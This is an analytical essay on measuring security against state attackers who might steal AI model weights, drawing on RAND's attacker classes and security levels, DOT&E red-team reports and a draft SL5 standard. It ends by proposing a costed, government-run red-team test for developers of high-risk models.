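Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. It used four Windows zero-days and certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies, and it reached computers that had no internet connection. News reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

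Estimates of Stuxnet's cost differ enormously. Symantec thought that five to ten core developers had needed about six months, not counting testers and managers. Ten people working for six months at $250 an hour would cost $2.5 million. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported a cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, which it attributed to the former CIA director Michael Hayden. Even the lower end of that range is 400 times the labour cost. Either estimate may be wrong, but they may also measure different things. Symantec counted the people who wrote the code, while a total for the whole operation could include spies, intelligence about the plant and centrifuges for testing, all of which an analyst would miss by pricing the attack from its code.

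All three operations came to light, so they are an unusual sample. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. An estimate based on discovered attacks will therefore understate how often the most advanced methods are used and how well they work.

### RAND's objection to pricing an attack

RAND also objects to any use of cost to measure how difficult an attack is for a state. In its example, an analyst estimates that "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop" a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. (The amount is illustrative.) States with significant infrastructure routinely build such tools, maintain them and use them many times, so the marginal cost of their next attack is much lower than the total cost.

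Suppose a state already has the exploit and needs $10,000 of staff time for another operation. An analyst who adds the full $500,000 development cost will report $510,000, which is 51 times the actual cost. If Google then makes Chrome twice as hard to exploit without fixing this flaw, the analyst's estimate rises to over $1 million, but the state's next attack still costs $10,000.

Reuse does carry a cost, however, because each attack may expose the tool. If o is the cost of running the operation, d the chance that it exposes the exploit, and R the cost of a replacement, the expected marginal cost is

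M = o + d·R

With a 5% chance of exposure, the state's next attack costs $10,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $35,000. Against a company that would catch the exploit 40% of the time, the attack costs $210,000. A company that can't make Chrome safer can still make an attack more expensive by improving its monitoring.

RAND's objection shows that a market price can't be treated as a state's cost. It may still be possible to estimate the marginal cost, but that requires knowing which tools the state already owns, and states keep this secret.

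### How well official red teams portray states

US military red teams should be better than commercial ones at imitating states, because they can work with intelligence agencies and they attack live military networks. DOT&E has sponsored and observed such attacks since 2003, and its reports describe how far the teams still fall short of real state attackers.

The newest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), describes several ways the teams have become more realistic. They ran six long campaigns and used access gained at commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions. In nine other missions, teams tested the physical security of military sites and found weaknesses at several sites that made later network attacks possible. DOT&E still wants to give teams better tools and let them cause a wider range of effects during exercises. Some tests of individual weapons and computer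 systems also put certain networks off limits.

In the same report, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they would face in combat. Over the previous nine years, the rate was 30%. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason systems fell short. The improvement could reflect better defences, a different mix of systems, weaker attackers or chance. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time.

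A year earlier, DOT&E found that red teams had more trouble getting into many networks and staying there, but that the teams "often lack the tools, time, and other resources" of the adversaries they imitate. Most assessment teams also couldn't see all the classified intelligence about those adversaries. DOT&E found that the teams could get into critical networks if they had enough time and resources, and concluded that the Pentagon must assume its adversaries could too.

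DOT&E's fiscal 2023 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, reports that the teams had lost many experienced operators and would need years to recover. It also describes how three red teams imitated a patient attacker by working for about six months across several regions, whereas a typical exercise lasts one or two weeks. DOT&E expected a persistent adversary to get through any outer defence eventually, and found that defences against intruders already inside were often lacking.

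The fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes "a large gap" between advanced attackers and the red teams' ability to imitate them. It attributes the gap to short tests, limited tools and tactics, unrealistic rules, and poor planning of whole campaigns. In at least two commands that year, the teams failed to break in or move around even after receiving access to the network. DOT&E concluded only that defences had improved against low- and mid-level threats. It had too little data to judge whether missions would survive an attack by an advanced adversary.

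Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, reported a similar pattern for fiscal 2018. Red teams were finding networks harder to breach, but DOT&E estimated that defences were not improving faster than the adversaries were.

Some of the reasons are in how the military organises its teams. *Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering* (Schab, 2017) described teams of 8 to 15 people, most of them military staff who changed posts every few years. Official certification checked that a team could work on live networks without damaging them, but not whether it could imitate a particular adversary. Instructors often told teams to make their activity easy to detect so that they could see when defenders noticed, whereas a spy would try to stay hidden. Some commanders admitted off the record that they restricted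 red teams for fear of looking bad.

A commercial red team may have more skilled people than a military one, since DOT&E reports that many military operators leave for better-paid private jobs. But it has even less access to intelligence about states, so hiring from the private sector closes only part of the gap between a red team's capability and a state's.

### Giving the team what a state would have

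A company can give the red team what a state's abilities would achieve, instead of trying to pay for those abilities. An assumed-breach test does this by giving the team a foothold. Schab describes US military exercises that already work this way, and DOT&E advised in its fiscal 2024 report routinely giving teams immediate access.

| What a state might have | What the company gives the team | What the test still leaves out |
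|---|---|---|
| A zero-day in server software | The ability to run a program on one server | Whether the real exploit would raise an alarm |
| Control of a supplier | A harmless test program inside a supplier's update | Which supplier the state would choose |
| A recruited engineer | A volunteer engineer's login, badge and help | How hard recruitment would be |
| Intercepted communications | Copies of selected messages and network traffic | What years of interception would reveal |
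| A secret legal order | Data that a cloud provider holds for the company | What else the provider could be forced to do |
| Years of preparation | Design documents and earlier test reports | Changes that a patient insider could make |

The result is a conditional statement, such as "a team with $1 million and control of any one server did not reach the weights". The company doesn't have to guess what a state would pay to gain control of the server. If control of a single server is enough to reach the weights, the company needs another barrier between the server and the weights, whatever the exploit costs.

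The number of tests grows quickly if the state may have more than one of these advantages. Testing each of RAND's eight attack methods for OC4 and OC5 separately would take eight exercises, or $8 million at $1 million each. Testing every pair would take another 28 exercises. The company would have to choose the most dangerous combinations, and it could choose wrongly. It also can't give the red team a method known only to intelligence services.

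### Assuming that a layer falls

RAND's benchmarks allow for unknown attack methods by requiring two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The designer assumes that an attacker will defeat some layer by means nobody predicted, and makes sure that others remain.

How much the extra layers help depends on how independent they are. If a state has a chance q of defeating each of k independent layers, it defeats all of them with probability qᵏ. Now suppose there is also a chance s that one shared weakness defeats every layer at once. The probability becomes

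s + (1 − s)·qᵏ

| Layers | q = 50%, no shared weakness | q = 80%, no shared weakness | q = 50%, 10% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 17% | 10% |

If the layers share a weakness, going from four layers to eight lowers the state's chance of success only from 16% to 10%. Shared weaknesses are common. Two layers may have the same operating system, supplier or administrator, and a state can defeat both by compromising what they share.

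A red team can look for such weaknesses cheaply. The company gives the team one capability at a time, such as an administrator's account, and counts how many layers still work. If the team can use the account to switch off five of eight layers, those five should count as one. This test measures the layers' independence without an estimate of the state's budget. But it can't measure q, and a company that assumes q is 50% when it is really 80% will badly underestimate its risk.

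### Asking experts

People who have worked for intelligence services may know what states can do, even if they can't give details. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. With their help, it scored how feasible each attack method is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score roughly represents the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with basic security.

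The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as stealing passwords or exploiting known flaws. Their opinions varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and recruited insiders. They varied especially on access to zero-days at scale and on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical signals such as a machine's radio emissions. Experts therefore disagree most about many of the methods that a red team can't test.

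RAND describes its scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a strict average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. A single score can hide serious disagreement. Suppose four experts score a method 1 for OC4 and a fifth, who has seen it used, scores it 3. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1. RAND generally placed a security measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it stops, so under simple averaging SL4 would not include the defence against this method. RAND did overrule experts when existing evidence directly contradicted them, but this doesn't help if the evidence is secret.

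A company could ask for the whole range of scores and the reasons behind the extremes. It could also ask the same experts to predict the results of red team tests. Good predictions would show that an expert understands the company's defences, though not necessarily a foreign state.

### Using the results as evidence about states

A successful red team attack is strong evidence that a state could succeed. RAND assumes this in its attacker classes, where each class has all the abilities of the weaker ones, and DOT&E reasons the same way when it tells the Pentagon to assume that adversaries can match its own teams. The inference is weaker if the company gave the team something the state couldn't get, or if the team took a greater risk of detection than a cautious spy would.

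A red team's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. Suppose a company starts with an 80% belief that a particular state could steal its weights. An ordinary $1 million team would fail 85% of the time if the state could steal them, and always if it couldn't. One failure would then lower the company's estimate only from 80% to 77%. Now suppose the company gives the team an engineer's login and control of one server, both of which the state could obtain. If this better-equipped team would fail only 40% of the time when the state could steal the weights, one failure would lower the estimate from 80% to 62%.

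The ordinary test arguably still matters. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount their most highly resourced operations. Most state attacks on a company will be less ambitious, and a network that stops a competent $1 million team should stop some of them. Such a network may also force a state to use a scarce exploit or risk a valuable agent, which could make the state choose another target.

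This argument is weakest for the companies that most need protection. A state saves its rare, expensive operations for the targets it wants most, which could include the weights of a leading AI model. If an ordinary red team fails to breach a company with such a model, the result is some evidence about routine state espionage but almost none about a determined attempt to steal the weights.

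## Attacker cost in the security levels for AI developers

RAND's security levels specify which attackers an AI developer should be able to keep out, up to a state making a determined attempt to steal its model weights. Each level describes an attacker, including a budget in dollars, and then lists controls. A company can therefore claim a level by having the controls, without anyone measuring how much an attacker would have to spend.

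### Five classes of attack

RAND sorts attacks into five classes called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, not organisations, so one state may run attacks in several of them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, repeat the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
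|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools; no access to the target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider's access |
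| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The staffing and budgets in these descriptions don't always match. A hundred people working for a year put in about 200,000 hours. At $250 an hour, the consultancy rate in the red team's ledger, that would cost $50 million, five times OC4's $10 million budget. That budget works out to $50 an hour, which is closer to a government salary, though the definition doesn't specify whether it has to cover salaries. At the consultancy rate, a company that spends $10 million on a red team gets about 20 people for a year instead of 100.

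The budget rises only tenfold between OC3 and OC4. Much of the difference between a criminal syndicate and an intelligence agency comes from things in the last column of the table that a commercial red team can't buy.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. But the two attack very differently, and a senior researcher who decides to copy the weights may need hardly any money.

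The dollar limits stay the same while AI agents make attacks cheaper. The $168 attack on the Zero Energy range would fit within OC1's budget, although RAND meant that class to describe hobbyists.

### What each level promises

Each security level corresponds to one class of attack.

| Level | Claim | Attacks | Example of a control it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Amateur attempts (OC1) | A second proof of identity at login |
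| SL2 | "can likely thwart" | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Storing weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Criminal syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart" | Most standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
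| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND gives no number for "likely". A company with a 90% chance of stopping an OC4 operation and one with a 99% chance could both reasonably say that they would likely thwart it, but the difference matters because attackers can try again. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten independent operations targeted each company, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 65% for the first company and about 10% for the second.

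The claim for SL5 is weaker still, because it requires only a plausible argument that the defences would work. RAND had good reason to be cautious, since in 2024 it judged that no company could yet achieve SL5, and its experts disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### From attacker to checklist

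RAND produced its lists of controls in four steps:

1. It listed 38 ways to attack model weights.
2. With its experts, it scored how feasible each method was for each class of attack, from 1 to 5.
3. It placed the controls against each method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1.
4. It revised the lists with the experts, for example by adding layers of defence in case some failed.

If an attack method scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the controls against it first appear at SL4, so a company aiming for SL3 can leave them out.

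The budgets affect the lists only through the experts' scores in step 2. The experts assumed a victim with little more than SL1's controls, so their scores help show which attacks a company has to stop, but not whether the chosen controls would stop them. They also counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft would need several other methods. No step estimates the cost of getting past everything on the SL3 list, so the $1 million in OC3 describes the attacker RAND had in mind, not a measurement of what SL3 can withstand.

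The scores also become outdated. RAND assessed what was feasible at the time and expected some scores to change substantially. If AI agents let hobbyists carry out an attack that used to require a professional, the attack's score for OC1 rises above 1 and the controls against it belong in SL1. A company with every control on the old SL1 list would then no longer meet the definition of SL1.

RAND describes the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It intends them to inform a security team's decisions, and a company may achieve the same protection in another way. But outsiders have little else to check when assessing a company's level, so in practice the lists become the standard. As with the IEC levels for industrial plants, inspectors look for controls even though the levels are defined in terms of an attacker.

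### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, is turning the highest security level, SL5, into a formal standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take OC5, an attacker with 1,000 people and $1 billion, as their main adversary. Their first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and more secure AI chips. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The project's summary, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, warns that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

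The draft requires several kinds of test, but none in which a team attacks with a stated budget.

| Subject of the test | What the company or supplier must do | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of data | Try to get data out of the protected system | How often |
| Hardware from suppliers | Look for counterfeits, confirm where parts came from, check settings and inspect the parts | How often and how thoroughly |
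| AI chips | Check on a sample that the security features work, for example that a chip rejects unsigned code | The size of the sample |

This is only a partial standard. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's rules for classified cloud systems and could add more tests.

The draft is based on a NIST catalogue of controls, which recommends using diverse technologies partly because they increase "the adversary work factor". Thiergart and colleagues accordingly require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. Neither document estimates how much effort the second device adds for an attacker.

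One control is hardware at the edge of the area that holds the weights, which limits how much data can leave per second. An attacker can't overcome this limit just by spending more. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second, sending them out would take about 185 days, even for an attacker who controls every computer inside. Storing the weights less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, but sending it would still take about 46 days.

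As with a safe, this delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. It also applies to only one route. A thief who carries out a disk avoids the data-rate limit, so the draft also requires alarms on the building. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open and within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the data rate, which depends on the threat and the size of the model.

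The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use RAND's classes of attack. Of the 44 attack methods they identify, six are specific to insights, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or drawing information out of a former employee.

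A hardware limit on outgoing data does little to protect an insight that somebody can explain in a few sentences. The experts judged several attack methods feasible even for OC1, mainly because they exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords and careless talk. Even if a company's weights would cost $1 million to steal, an employee might still tell a stranger at a conference the method for training its next model. The stranger would need enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to use the method, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

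The main defence is dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. ISL2 requires teams to share sensitive research only with those who need it, and ISL4 adds separate security assessments and red-team exercises for each compartment. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site.

Because these restrictions disrupt research, a company may choose different levels for different assets, for example SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. A claim to have reached "level 4" should therefore specify the asset.

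The method behind the new levels fixes one weakness in the original. Twenty experts judged how feasible each attack was and how well it could be countered, and RAND compared the two judgements to find levels that were too weak or too strong. These judgements are still opinions rather than results from attacking the defences. RAND also held the workshop in May 2025, before the release of models that have since made hacking much cheaper.

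### What developers have promised

In 2025, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, reviewed companies' public commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

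A company's promise to reach SL2 implies an attacker budget of $10,000, because SL2 is defined by OC2, the attacker category with that budget. But the company could treat the promise as a list of controls and ignore the budget. Neither commitment, as Nevo describes it, includes an explicit attacker budget or a test with recorded costs.

Anthropic has been more specific about the attackers it doesn't expect to stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-day exploits, as "out of scope" for the protections it then had. Anthropic also wrote that every other frontier developer falls short and that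 it was investing heavily to close the gap.

This exclusion depends on the attacker's methods, not on how much the attacker spends. A state that spends $10 million using only known flaws would apparently be in scope, while one that reuses a zero-day chain at a marginal cost of $10,000 would not.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may also conflict with SL3. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic counts such a person as sophisticated, its safeguards aren't designed to meet all of SL3.

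### The dispute of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal's account of the article, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report.

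Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has studied security at both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because an outsider can compare a company's public statements with RAND's list, but can't see whether the controls work or whether the company has others it keeps secret. The rating could be too low or too high.

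Anthropic's risk report supports the broader conclusion that a capable state could probably steal its weights. Neither that report nor the newspaper's, as Faisal describes it, establishes whether the company meets SL3. The newspaper's report, by his description, doesn't identify missing controls or give test results or attack costs. A company "just below SL3" might lack one control out of dozens, or a criminal group might be able to steal its weights for $200,000.

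### A requirement with a price

A costed test would give both sides something more definite to argue about. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to enforce security standards, drawing on seven US compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its strictest option, which would need a new law, combines required controls with required outcomes and includes independent penetration tests by the government.

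The outcome part of such a law might contain the following requirement, written for OC3.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Asset | The complete weights of any model that the regulator classes as high-risk. Teams try to copy a dummy file of the same size with the same protection. |
| Attacker | At least ten experienced professionals per team, chosen by the regulator, with the best available AI agents and no safeguards on them |
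| Budget | $1 million per team for labour, tools and AI, with labour charged at $250 an hour |
| Starting access | An ordinary employee's laptop and login; the defenders don't know about the test |
| Success chance | Less than 50% within six months |
| Evidence | Five independent teams all fail |
| Date | The result names the month and the AI models used, and expires after a year |
| Retest | All five teams return every year. AI agents attack a copy of the network every quarter, and within 30 days of the release of a much stronger model. |

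The budget pays for at most 4,000 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work by ten people. They have six months, so they can wait for an opportunity or work slowly enough to avoid notice.

A separate test should cover insiders. The red team might get a senior researcher's access but only $50,000, since RAND assumes that insiders have far more access than money.

The 50% limit is much less strict than the public might expect, but five failed attacks can't support a much stronger claim. Supporting a 10% limit would take 29 failed attacks and cost $29 million. AI agents can provide some of that evidence for far less money. At the price of the Zero Energy attack, 29 runs would cost about $4,900, but they would measure only how that agent performs against that copy of the network.

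A rule that allows no successes will also fail many well-defended companies. Allowing one success among eight teams is about as strict at the 50% limit, but much fairer to a company that is well below it:

| True chance that one team succeeds | Company passes if all five teams fail | Company passes if at most one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 26% |
| 10% | 59% | 81% |
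| 2% | 90% | 99% |

The second rule costs $8 million instead of $5 million. The extra $3 million seems worth paying if a failed test can stop a company from using its model. The company would still have to close the route that the successful team found.

The same design becomes impractical at higher levels. Five OC4 budgets total $50 million and five OC5 budgets total $5 billion, and the teams would still lack a state's methods. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises, led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, that would use zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. Those agencies could use techniques that commercial testers can't replicate, but the regulator would have to rely on them to report honestly which methods they had held back.

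### Objections to the requirement

Companies might prepare for the test instead of for real attackers, for example by guarding the dummy file especially well or assigning extra staff to watch the network when they expect a team. The regulator can make this harder by choosing the start date, the employee whose login the team receives, and the location of the dummy file. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection, including training, research and the public service, and a company that knows which one the teams will attack can neglect the other four. Some preparation is welcome, since closing the routes that red teams use also stops criminals.

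Publishing the results could help attackers. Mitch and colleagues include public disclosure of non-compliance among the penalties in their strictest option, but if a company were named as soon as it failed, criminals would learn that $1 million might be enough. If everything were kept secret, the public would have only the same kind of argument as in December. A reasonable compromise is to give the regulator the full report at once, and to publish the result, budget, starting access and date after the company has had 90 days to make repairs.

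The cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, because five million dollars a year is very little beside the tens of billions that Nevo expects SL5 data centres to cost. A small company might not be able to afford it, which is why the requirement covers only high-risk models. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and keep small firms out of the market. But Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own may fall behind its competitors. A rule for every developer of high-risk models would reduce that disadvantage.

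The hardest problem is that a pass could give false assurance. It would mean a team with $1 million and an employee's login probably has less than an even chance of taking the weights. Few people would find that reassuring, but a company could shorten it to "passed the government's red-team test" and let customers assume its models are safe from China. The law could require any public mention of a pass to include the budget, the starting access, the date and the methods the teams could not use.

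Even with that rule, the test should supplement RAND's list of controls, not replace it. A lawful team can't bribe or blackmail an engineer, so the regulator still has to check that no engineer can copy the weights alone. For SL3, the test and the list together would give much better evidence than the list by itself.
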